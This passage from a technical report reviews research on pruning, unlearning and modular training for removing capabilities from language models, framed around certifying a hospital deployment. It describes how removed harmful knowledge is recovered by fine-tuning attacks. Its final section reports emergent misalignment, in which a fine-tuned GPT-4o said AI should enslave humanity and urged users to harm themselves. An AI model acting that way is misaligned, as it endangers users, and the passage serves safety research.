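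The team scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions and answers, ignoring the sign because a weight can matter to ordinary work whether its score is positive or negative. They pruned only weights that ranked high on the harmful list but not on the harmless one. These made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model, or 40,000 to 80,000 of Llama's 8 billion weights.

An automated marker then rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal or harmless) to 1 (fully compliant and specific). Under a strong attack on its safeguards, unpruned Llama scored 0.79. Pruning that lowered accuracy on trivia questions by at most five percentage points reduced this score by 82%, and reduced the Qwen models' scores by 95% and 91%. These requests came from the same collection as the ones used to choose which weights to prune. The removal was far from complete, since on a separate collection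 Llama's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35 and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46 after pruning.

The choice of weights mattered. When Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights of similar size in the same parts of the model, almost nothing changed. Pruning the next-ranked weights on the harmful list reduced harmful answers, but by less than pruning the top-ranked ones.

Pruning weights linked to one type of harm also reduced other types. For example, removing weights chosen using only requests for malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence. The team had excluded examples that belonged to both the category used for pruning and the one used for testing, so shared examples do not explain this effect. An examiner could not treat "writes malware" and "writes hate speech" as separate capabilities in these models.

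### The cost to harmless tasks

Scores on most general benchmarks changed little. Accuracy on trivia fell from 68% to 64% for Llama and from 69% to 65% for the 14-billion-weight Qwen. Instruction following declined the most, partly because the pruned models refused more often.

The effect was much larger on harmless questions about personal finance. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, so the team suspected that ordinary financial advice might suffer too. Llama refused 2% of the harmless questions before pruning and 70% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the one with 14 billion weights now began 73% of its replies with an apology. None of this showed up on the standard benchmarks, so an examiner who checked only general scores would have approved a change that left Llama of little use to a bank.

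Orgad and colleagues also tested whether their method could isolate any ability they chose. They repeated the procedure with factual knowledge as the target, using 1,000 trivia questions. In all three models, factual accuracy and the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion, so the method did not isolate factual knowledge as it had isolated the ability to write harmful answers. A better method might still do so, but the contrast shows that this method does not produce such a clean result for every target.

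Training seems to create much of this separability. Under one attack, with the same five-point limit on trivia, pruning cut harmful answers by 92% in the finished Llama model but by only 48% in the version that had only been pre-trained. In OLMo 3, a 7-billion-weight model, with refusals disabled and a ten-point limit, pruning cut harmful answers by 39% after the model had learned to follow instructions, and by 94% after a later stage that trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. A certificate that relied on two abilities being separable would have to name the training stage, because further training could change the result.

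### Little overlap does not mean independence

Orgad and colleagues then compared four abilities that all concern harm: producing a harmful answer, refusing a request, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting that it is. They found a set of weights for each ability and measured the overlap between each pair of sets with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Every pair had an index below 0.033, so two sets of equal size would share at most about 6% of their weights.

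Pruning one ability could still change another greatly. When the team pruned the explanation weights in the 14-billion-weight Qwen, its score for harmful answers under attack rose from 0.17 to 0.51. Pruning the explanation weights in Llama left trivia accuracy almost unchanged, but the model became incoherent on harm-related tasks, and the share of harmful requests it correctly identified fell from 99% to 17%. Pruning detection did fairly little damage to other abilities in Qwen, but in Llama trivia accuracy and coherence collapsed along with detection.

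Removing one ability can strongly affect another even when their sets of weights overlap little. Each set contains only the top-ranked weights, and an ability may also need thousands of weights further down its list. One ability may also use the output of another without sharing any weights with it. Finally, part of the low overlap results from the method itself, which excludes the weights that matter most for ordinary tasks, and those are the weights that different abilities are most likely to share.

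Even the small overlap is well above chance. Two random sets that each contained 0.001% of a model's weights would have an index of about 0.000005, so an index of 0.01 would be about 2,000 times higher.

Removing one ability also doesn't necessarily harm another that shares weights with it, because the model may have a way to do the second task without those weights. Comparing weights can suggest which abilities to test, but an examiner who wants to know whether a change to one ability affects another has to make the change and test both.

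### Twenty-four abilities in one small model

In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) tried to remove 24 abilities, one at a time, from a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion weights. They left the original weights alone and trained a small correction to add to them. For each question, the training pushed the model towards giving a right and a wrong answer equal probability. For instance, when asked what bees make, the model should give "milk" the same probability as "honey". A penalty discouraged the correction from affecting general text.

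The team measured collateral damage by average accuracy on a separate set of questions covering all 24 abilities and by perplexity on encyclopedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty, so lower is better. At the start, accuracy was 49.7% and perplexity was 11.1. The table shows seven of the 24 results.

| Ability targeted | Accuracy on it, before and after | Perplexity after | Average accuracy after |
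|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% → 0% | 11.1 | 51.6% |
| Moral reasoning | 94% → 19% | 11.2 | 48.0% |
| World knowledge | 76% → 66% | 12.4 | 45.4% |
| Common sense | 95% → 56% | 12.4 | 37.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 62% → 24% | 17.2 | 42.6% |
| Memory and context | 75% → 42% | 18.0 | 42.2% |
| Language generation | 100% → 78% | 50.6 | 41.5% |

Language generation was the hardest ability to isolate. Removing less than a quarter of it more than quadrupled perplexity, which Fu and colleagues attribute to its reliance on broad, shared circuitry. The world-knowledge edit raised perplexity far less, but world knowledge was not cleanly separable either. Each edit lowered average accuracy by about 0.4 points for every point it removed from its target. The world-knowledge edit also lowered accuracy on its target by only ten points, or about four questions at most, since each test had 20 to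 40 questions.

Removing reading comprehension or the ability to keep track of context, the abilities closest to the hospital's task, also weakened other abilities considerably. This is a reason to expect that changes elsewhere in a model would affect how it reads letters, although the experiment did not test whether they do.

Despite scoring zero on arithmetic, the model may not have lost the ability completely. The paper's main measure is how often the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of zero may mean that the edit taught the model to prefer wrong answers, which it could do only if it could still tell them from right ones. The average over all 24 abilities, including arithmetic, still rose slightly.

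In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found that arithmetic can also suffer when it is not the target. To stop a 7-billion-weight model from reciting its training data, they split some of its weight matrices into components, kept those that mattered across many texts and removed those that seemed to matter for only a few. Exact recitation of training passages fell from nearly 100% to 3%. Logical reasoning stayed at 95% to 106% of its original level, and answering questions from a supplied text at 93% to 99%. Answering questions from memory fell to between 74% and 86% of its original level, and arithmetic to between 66% and 74%.

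In one math word problem, the edited model had to add up the sheep in three cities. It wrote the same steps as the original model, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Accuracy also fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on naming companies' chief executives but barely changed on naming countries' largest cities.

In a discharge letter, reading a drug name from the page resembles answering from a supplied text, which the model still did well after the edit. Working out "half the previous dose" takes arithmetic, which the edit impaired. A model edited to protect copyright could therefore get most lines of a medication list right and still introduce wrong doses.

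### Unlearning knowledge with two uses

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge or a chosen capability. Developers are interested in it partly because dangerous knowledge often overlaps with knowledge that has legitimate uses. For example, a security engineer who fixes a flaw needs much of what an attacker needs to exploit it. *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that filtering such a subject out of the training data would also remove its harmless uses, which leaves removal after training as a possible alternative. But *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) criticises existing benchmarks for not checking whether someone could still extract the removed information, or whether the model still answers harmless questions on related topics.

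Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested both kinds of question by applying 12 unlearning methods to models with 3 to 32 billion weights. In the main experiment, they tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from the 8-billion-weight Llama while keeping neighbouring knowledge of virology, college biology and ordinary computer security.

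They sorted the methods by their effects inside the model. For each kind of text, they measured how sensitive the model's loss was to each weight, and how much unlearning changed that sensitivity. The table shows their four groups alongside results from ordinary tests. Falls in accuracy are relative to the original accuracy, and the last column gives the percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions that returned after brief retraining.

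| Effect inside the model | Methods | Fall on hazardous questions | Fall on neighbouring questions | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | Under 1% | Under 2% | Under 1 point |
| Largest on the target | 1 | 48% | 28% | 27 points |
| At least as large on neighbouring text | 4 | 9–54% | 7–49% | 6–30 points |
| Spread across general text | 4 | 55–59% | 57–59% | About 1 point at most (three tested) |

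Every method that removed much of the hazardous knowledge also caused a substantial loss of related knowledge. The last group of methods reduced the score on hazardous knowledge to the level of guessing, but general ability collapsed too.

Internal measurements again predicted poorly what the model could do. One method changed the model's internal sensitivity more on neighbouring text (18%) than on the hazardous text it targeted (8%), yet accuracy fell less on neighbouring questions (7%) than on hazardous ones (9%). Across the 12 methods, internal and behavioural measures of how well the damage was confined to the target were essentially uncorrelated.

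The side effects depended on the target as much as on the method. When Ataee and Triantafillou targeted memorised passages about one fictional universe, a method that had done badly on hazardous knowledge changed the model's sensitivity by 13% on the target and only 0.03% on neighbouring text. A novel's characters and plot have little to do with a model's other abilities, whereas virology and computer security are closely connected to the rest of biology and computer science.

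Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, met the same difficulty with a method designed for knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses. He first recorded the patterns of internal activity that harmless questions about sensitive subjects produced, then allowed only changes that had no effect along the main directions of those patterns. Across the four models he tested, which had 3 to 4 billion weights each, general accuracy fell in every configuration that substantially reduced hazardous knowledge. In the clearest case, accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions dropped from 38% to 28% (guessing would score 25%), while general accuracy dropped from 52% to 32%.

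That model still answered 99.8% of the harmless questions in the sensitive area. But this figure counts answers whether or not they were correct, so it is weak evidence that the useful knowledge survived.

Another of Ronchetti's models, a Qwen with 4 billion weights, shows how a safeguard can look like removal. After the edit, it complied with 4% of hazardous requests, down from 23%, but its accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell only from 49% to 48%. The model was less willing to help but still knew nearly as much, so its results could support a "will not" claim but not a "cannot" claim.

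### How removed abilities return

Knowledge that seems to be gone often comes back with a little further training. In the experiment by Ataee and Triantafillou, five methods weakened hazardous knowledge without wrecking the model, and all five allowed some recovery. The three wrecked models that were retrained recovered almost nothing, because they had too little ability left to build on. Resistance to retraining is therefore good evidence of removal only if the model still works.

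Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on a small set of harmful examples, and much of the ability to give harmful answers returned. They conclude that pruning had damaged the models' ability to produce such answers more than the knowledge behind them. But some of the new answers had the format of a harmful answer without the substance, and a second automated judge rated them less useful to a malicious person than the unpruned models' answers.

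Ronchetti compared his method with ordinary unlearning, which lost half its effect within 30 steps of further training. His method showed no recovery in 100 steps, but he acknowledges that there was little to recover. The original effect was about 42 questions out of 1,987 for ordinary unlearning and about 24 for his method.

Removed material can return after fine-tuning on data that does not contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines such cases and finds that a shared topic explains only part of the effect. It identifies similar sentence structure as the main hidden cause. An integrator could therefore accidentally undo a removal by fine-tuning on harmless text such as discharge letters. A certificate that a model lacks some knowledge would have to either exclude further training or include tests done after it.

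### Which abilities look separable

The strongest evidence that an ability can be removed separately comes from work on harmful answers in models with extensive safety training. Researchers could greatly reduce these answers with only a modest loss of performance on most other tasks, but reducing one type of harmful answer also reduced others, and performance on closely related harmless subjects got worse. Memorised passages are also fairly separable, especially when they concern an isolated subject, although a broad attempt to remove them damaged arithmetic. Arithmetic may be easy to disable, but the evidence comes from one small model and a doubtful measure.

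Language generation, reading comprehension, general factual knowledge, and hazardous knowledge that overlaps with legitimate science all seem entangled with many other abilities. The hospital's task draws mostly on entangled abilities like these, so an examiner should expect that changes made for other customers could affect it.

All these models are small by the standards of 2026, and abilities may be easier to separate in larger ones. Within the Qwen family, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers from trivia knowledge at 1.5 billion weights, could do so with significant losses at 7 billion, and did best at 14 and 32 billion. Because that trend covers only one ability in one family, it is weak evidence about whether reading comprehension would separate in a much larger model. Results also vary between models for the same method. The unlearning method that confined its effects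 best in the 8-billion-weight Llama did almost nothing in a 32-billion-weight Qwen.

A pruning experiment can show that one ability depends on particular weights and that damaging them harms another, but it can't rule out that other abilities also depend on them, because researchers test only some abilities and the model may compensate for some damage. Failing to remove one ability without harming another doesn't prove that the two are inseparable, since another method might succeed. Researchers can check a method against the right answer in models they train with a known degree of entanglement, but not in ordinary models, because nobody knows in advance where those store an ability.

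Even if an edit caused no visible damage to other abilities, the hospital would still need a new test on its own letters, because a test of 1,000 trivia questions cannot reliably detect a change as small as the hospital's limit on dangerous errors.

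## Models trained to keep capabilities apart

Researchers who edit finished models have to work with the arrangement of abilities that training produced. A developer could instead shape that arrangement from the start, either by withholding text on a subject or by controlling which weights each text can change. If this worked well, an examiner could rely on a designed boundary between, say, virology and the model's other abilities.

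### Leaving text out

In data filtering, the developer runs a classifier (a small model that labels text) over the training data and removes whatever the classifier assigns to an unwanted subject. Errors do harm whether they leave unwanted text in or take useful text out. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and it discarded more than 8% of the training data.

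Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a finer filter that works on single tokens. In one version, the model still reads the flagged tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. The other version also replaces them with a placeholder. Using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

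With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Scores in unrelated subjects stayed about the same, while biology scores fell slightly under token filtering. Filtering was also harder to undo than RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on the target subject. To restore the largest model's medical ability by fine-tuning it on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after filtering as after RMU.

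The drawback is that each training run produces one fixed set of capabilities. A developer that wanted to sell a model with virology capabilities to a vaccine laboratory and one without them to a hospital would have to train two models.

### Controlling which weights learn

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss (the model's error in predicting the text). Normally, every text can change every weight. In gradient routing, the developer blocks some of these changes depending on what the text is about, so that most of the learning on a chosen subject happens in a chosen region of the network.

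Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method and used it to remove abilities in three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in texts about the target subject, reduce or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the new ones absorb the subject.
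3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then briefly train the model on other text to repair the damage.

One experiment compared routing with filtering on children's stories, where the target was any story that mentioned forests or trees. When every target story was labelled, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the model's ability on the target stories, but the model also got worse at the other stories.

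Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once a region has learned part of a subject, it also helps to predict related text that nobody labelled, which leaves smaller errors for the rest of the network to learn from. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single internal dimension, and the dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Absorption makes up for missing labels, but a region may therefore hold more than its label suggests, so an examiner would have to test what else the model loses when the region is removed.

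In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "PCR", to one region. Deleting that region raised the loss slightly more on general text (by 1.9) than on hazardous biology texts (by 1.7). They then repaired the model by training it on general text and retrained it on two hazardous examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous texts, but only 0.03 above it on general text. The boundary therefore held to some extent, but only after further training had changed the weights that were meant to be kept.

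Shilov and colleagues published a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), in December 2025. The original method blocks the learning signal on its way back through the network, which also distorts learning elsewhere and still lets some weights outside the region change. SGTM lets the signal pass, then discards any change to weights that should not learn from that text. The developer sets aside some weights for the target subject and treats three kinds of text differently:

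| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Only those set aside |
| Confidently labelled as something else | All except those set aside, which count as zero | All except those set aside |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The training shown in the middle row prepares the model for this by teaching it to predict other text without those weights.

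Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They compared it with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict one. It also made the model slightly worse at predicting general text, about as much as training with 5% less compute would. Restoring biology to its original level took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology after SGTM, the same as after the strict filter, compared with 13 million after RMU.

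They also measured how much of the target capability a model learns outside its reserved weights when labels are missing. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but even the largest of these is tiny compared with general-purpose models.

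### One model with four removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, published in July 2026, is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of the model has a large core block and one small module per restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the core and of whichever modules are switched on. In the main experiment, training worked as follows:

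- On general text, the core predicts and learns. One time in five, a randomly chosen module joins in and learns too, so that the core gets used to working with modules on or off.
- On text from a restricted subject, the core and the matching module predict together. The module always learns, and the core learns about half the time.
- After training, the deployer keeps the modules a customer may have and deletes the others.

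Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies when it describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from restricted text. In this experiment, those weights learned from about half of that text.

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and record its loss on each subject throughout training. To score another model on a subject, they find the training step at which the baseline had the same loss and divide that step by the total number of steps. Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology papers falls to 3.0 after 5,000 steps and to 2.8 by the end. A model that finishes with a loss of 3.0 on those papers has a compute ratio of 5,000/10,000, or 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the fully trained baseline.

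A low ratio can correspond to a modest difference in skill, because loss falls more and more slowly during training. In this example, the baseline typically gives the correct next token a probability of 6.1%, and the model with a ratio of 0.5 gives it 5.0%.

One demonstration of deletion used a small model trained on children's stories, with four topics in modules. Given a story that began with a boy waking to a strange whirring sound, the model continued with a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and with tiny robots in the fields when it was off. The average compute ratio was 0.95 for topics that were on and 0.77 for topics that were off. Separately filtered models scored 0.96 and 0.78, so GRAM nearly matched training a model for each customer.

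The more realistic test used models with 800 million weights. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Four restricted subjects added about 40 million tokens each: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues compared five versions, one with no restricted subject and four with one each.

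GRAM roughly matched five separately filtered models on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed, with a fifth of the training compute. A simpler alternative did the same. It used an ordinary model trained on general text alone and then frozen, with a small set of extra weights (a LoRA adapter) added for each subject. But when several adapters were switched on together, they interfered with one another and performance fell. With all four GRAM modules active, the model predicted virology papers as well as it did with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained in that configuration. Because the four modules combine freely, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

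A model keeps much of its ability in a subject after the module for that subject is deleted. In a single run with 200 million weights, the average compute ratio for deleted subjects was 0.69, meaning the model still predicted specialist papers as well as the baseline had about two-thirds of the way through training. By a similar calculation, Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model would score about 0.0001 on medicine. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team removed. Rathi and Radford took out medical words wherever they occurred, whereas Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets, so ordinary web pages about viruses and computer security went into the core and the modules hold only what specialist papers add.

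The developer can also choose how strictly to separate capabilities. In the story model, the ratio for deleted topics was 0.69 if the core never learned from restricted stories and 0.89 if it always did. The ratio for general stories also rose, from 0.90 to 0.97. Some of what the core learns from a restricted subject is therefore useful elsewhere, and stricter separation loses it.

### Larger models and a fixed attack

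To test whether the separation holds in larger models, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the data in proportion. They kept virology switched on and deleted the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the compute ratio for deleted subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve at any subject mainly by learning general language, while larger ones also learn specialist knowledge that they cannot get from general text.

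The two largest sizes had only one run each, and the 5-billion-weight GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, which the team attributes to a change in how it processed batches. More important for certification, the ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out in their summary of the work that larger models are still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms. A claim that a model "cannot" help with a dangerous task depends on the model's absolute ability, so a falling ratio does not make the claim easier to support.

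The team then tried to restore the deleted subjects by fine-tuning each model on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens (about half a million tokens) from each deleted subject, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. Recovery was limited for GRAM, filtering and the adapters. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on the target as uncertain as possible, lost most of its effect. In the story model, where the attack was smaller, the ratio for deleted topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM and from 0.84 to 0.98 with MaxEnt.

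Larger models recovered less, but the attack used the same half a million tokens at every size. That is about 22% of the text on each subject used to train the 50-million-weight model, 1.3% for the 800-million-weight model and 0.2% for the 5-billion-weight model. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this shrinking share explains part of the trend, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover some ability even from a filtered model. In the SGTM experiment, biology was fully restored with 92 million tokens, about 175 times as many as the GRAM attack used, although the model and subject were different. A certificate based on the GRAM test would have to state the attacker's token budget as one of its conditions.

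### Whether entanglement causes the damage

Unlearning in ordinary models often damages neighbouring knowledge, and entanglement is the usual explanation. To test it, researchers need models that differ in entanglement but share the same data. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt produced such a set in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026). They trained six 254-million-weight models on the same Wikipedia text and applied SGTM to the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They used SGTM for a new purpose, to vary how closely biology was tied to other knowledge, so they kept the weights reserved for biology and left the removal to standard unlearning methods.

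First they checked that the models really differed. For each article, they averaged the activity in the model's final layer into a single point, then measured how far the biology points lay from those for other subjects. By all three measures they used, more SGTM meant more separation, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%. The separation between unrelated subjects and biology's neighbours (medicine, chemistry and the environment) also grew, but three to four times less, even though SGTM had treated both groups alike. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the articles on neighbouring subjects contained unlabelled biology, which absorption pulled towards the reserved weights.

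They then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. The table compares the most disentangled models with the one trained without SGTM.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | Trains the model to predict biology badly, concentrating on what it knows best, while training it on other text | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
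| RMU | Pushes internal activity on biology text in random directions | About 4 times lower | No clear order |
| WDR | Trains on other text while driving the weights away from their original values | About 1.3 times lower, within overlapping margins of error | Slightly lower, within overlapping margins of error |

The fourfold difference for RMU matters less than it seems, because RMU did very little damage to any of the models. One exception to the pattern was the model with 20% SGTM, which did about as well under RMU as the most disentangled models.

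Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone. They changed the training procedure, which may have altered other properties of the models, such as where they store knowledge. SGTM concentrates biology in a small set of weights, and an unlearning method might do less damage for that reason, even if the subjects shared just as much structure. The experiment is still much better evidence than comparisons between ordinary models, because it rules out differences in the data or the unlearning method. For an examiner, it suggests that later edits are safer for other abilities when a developer trains for separation, although the evidence covers one subject in small models and the damage never fell to zero.

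### How close this comes to partitioning

A deleted GRAM module meets part of aviation's standard for partitioning, because deleted weights cannot interfere with the remaining functions. GRAM also gives the examiner a known location for an unused function and a way to turn it off, which ordinary models lack.

A module that stays on can still affect other capabilities, because its output is added to the core's and every later layer works with the sum. In the story model, Roland and colleagues tried leaving out the step that trains the core with random modules switched on. The compute ratio on general stories was then 0.98 with all modules off and 0.87 with one on, so a module for one topic made the model worse at the others. With a moderate amount of this training, both figures were about 0.93. When a module was on for every batch of general text, the core came to depend on the modules, and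 its ratio fell to 0.79 without them. These models learn protection against interference to a degree that depends on the settings, whereas aviation requires a mechanism that holds even when the component misbehaves.

The core has no internal boundaries, and the hospital's task draws mostly on general abilities in the core. A module for medication lists could store specialist knowledge about drugs, but it would still need the core to read the letter, so the examiner would have to test the two together.

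Removable modules could nevertheless solve one of the hospital's problems. If its product uses only the core, the developer could freeze the core and retrain the virology module for a vaccine laboratory without changing the hospital's weights. The evidence from the hospital's 3,000 test letters would still apply, just as test evidence still applies to an unchanged aircraft component. Adapters on a frozen model offer the same benefit. The benefit ends when the developer updates the core, where most general improvements would go.

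The boundary around a module is also only as good as the labels. Roland et al. removed half the labels in a test on a model with 400 million weights. The ratio for deleted subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, so GRAM worked much better with missing labels. But those labels were removed at random, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss one kind of text, such as informal forum posts about viruses. Roland et al. list such errors as an open question. Overlapping subjects are harder still, because labelling cannot determine whether a fact about cell biology belongs to medicine or to weapons. Cloud et al. and Roland et al. both accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm another that is entangled with it.

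Apart from Rathi and Radford's exam questions, nearly all of this evidence is loss on text. Loss is a reasonable guide to general ability, but it averages over every token, so a model could be much worse at predicting virology papers and still supply the one step a novice needs. A ratio of 0.99 on general text also cannot show whether the model still meets the hospital's limit on dangerous errors. In addition, most of the models had only been pre-trained. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later training in following instructions would strengthen or weaken the separation, and the hospital would be buying a model that had been through that training.

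A user may also be able to supply the missing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model trained without a subject could still use dangerous information that someone pastes into the prompt, as filtered models can. On the forum LessWrong, under a copy of Roland and colleagues' summary of GRAM, one participant asked whether removal would remain useful once models could work out the missing knowledge themselves. Someone replied that it would, partly because the developer of a closed model could watch for suspicious material in prompts. Such monitoring is a safeguard, so a claim that the model "cannot" help would rest partly on evidence that it "will not". It is also unavailable once a developer has published the weights.

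### Use in deployed models

Of these methods, only data filtering has documented use in deployed frontier models. Rathi and Radford note that most frontier developers use basic filtering as part of their safety work. According to OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company reused the filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful material, especially on hazardous biology.

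Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, said in 2026 that it had not used the method in any production model and was not sure it ever would. Roland and colleagues expect that using it in production would take considerable effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. In a July 2026 post about open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned modular training as a possible way to make such models safer, but announced no plans to use it.

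The largest models in published gradient routing experiments are still much smaller than frontier models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026) used models with up to 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and up to 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. The method routes learning into adapters on a frozen, already trained model, so a developer would not have to repeat pre-training, by far the largest expense. But the frozen model keeps all its existing capabilities, so this approach can isolate only what the later training adds.

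## How fine-tuning for one task changes behaviour elsewhere

Companies that need a general-purpose model for a particular job often fine-tune an existing one, because that costs far less than training a new one. The hospital's integrator might fine-tune its model on a few thousand discharge letters, and the developer might fine-tune the next version for lawyers or programmers. In either case, the fine-tuning could succeed at the intended task and still change how the model behaves on others.

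### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and its behaviour changed on questions unrelated to code. *Nature* published a later version of the study in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. When asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model said, for example, that AI should enslave humanity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

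Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour outside the subject of the training data. The term does not cover a model that gives bad medical advice after being fine-tuned on it, or one that gives worse answers because it has become less capable.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave none on the eight selected questions.

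As a control, Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. Models fine-tuned on this version showed little of the broad misalignment, so the flawed code alone could not explain the effect. An examiner who knew only that a supplier had fine-tuned a model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code could not have told which version the supplier had used.

### Why a narrow lesson might spread

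Nadaf contrasts two explanations. On the inference account, training text is evidence about its author. Someone who hands over flawed code without comment is probably careless or malicious, but someone who presents it in a security course is probably teaching. If the model uses one internal representation of the author for every subject, training that changes it will change behaviour everywhere. On the accumulation account, the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour.

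Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, consider another possibility, that new training partly overwrites earlier safety training. If one shared structure carries the misalignment, an examiner might be able to monitor that structure, but if the side effects come from overwriting or from many unrelated weight changes, they could appear anywhere.

Nadaf tested the inference account on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights, in a study published in July 2026:

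1. He ran the same written answers through the untouched model twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. The wording of the answers did not change, so differences in the model's internal activity came from the description of the speaker.
2. For each of four subjects, he kept the four main directions in which the activity differed. Together, four such directions form a "subspace". The subspaces for different subjects overlapped about 650 times more than random ones would.
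3. He fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing all activity along the shared directions. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%.
4. He added activity along these directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning. Misaligned answers rose with the amount added, up to 45.4%, while a random direction of equal strength had no effect.

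This is good evidence that a structure already present in the model can carry broad misalignment. The removal result is less clear, because the fine-tuned model's score for the narrow behaviour it was supposed to learn also fell, from 0.90 to zero. The intervention may have removed the ability to represent any bad character, or any character at all. When Nadaf applied it only after fine-tuning, while the model was generating answers, it removed just 36% of the misalignment.

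The result of the course-material control also failed to replicate in this model's written answers. Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the same code with an educational purpose. He found the expected difference, though a small one, in a more sensitive measure, the direction of the first weight update.

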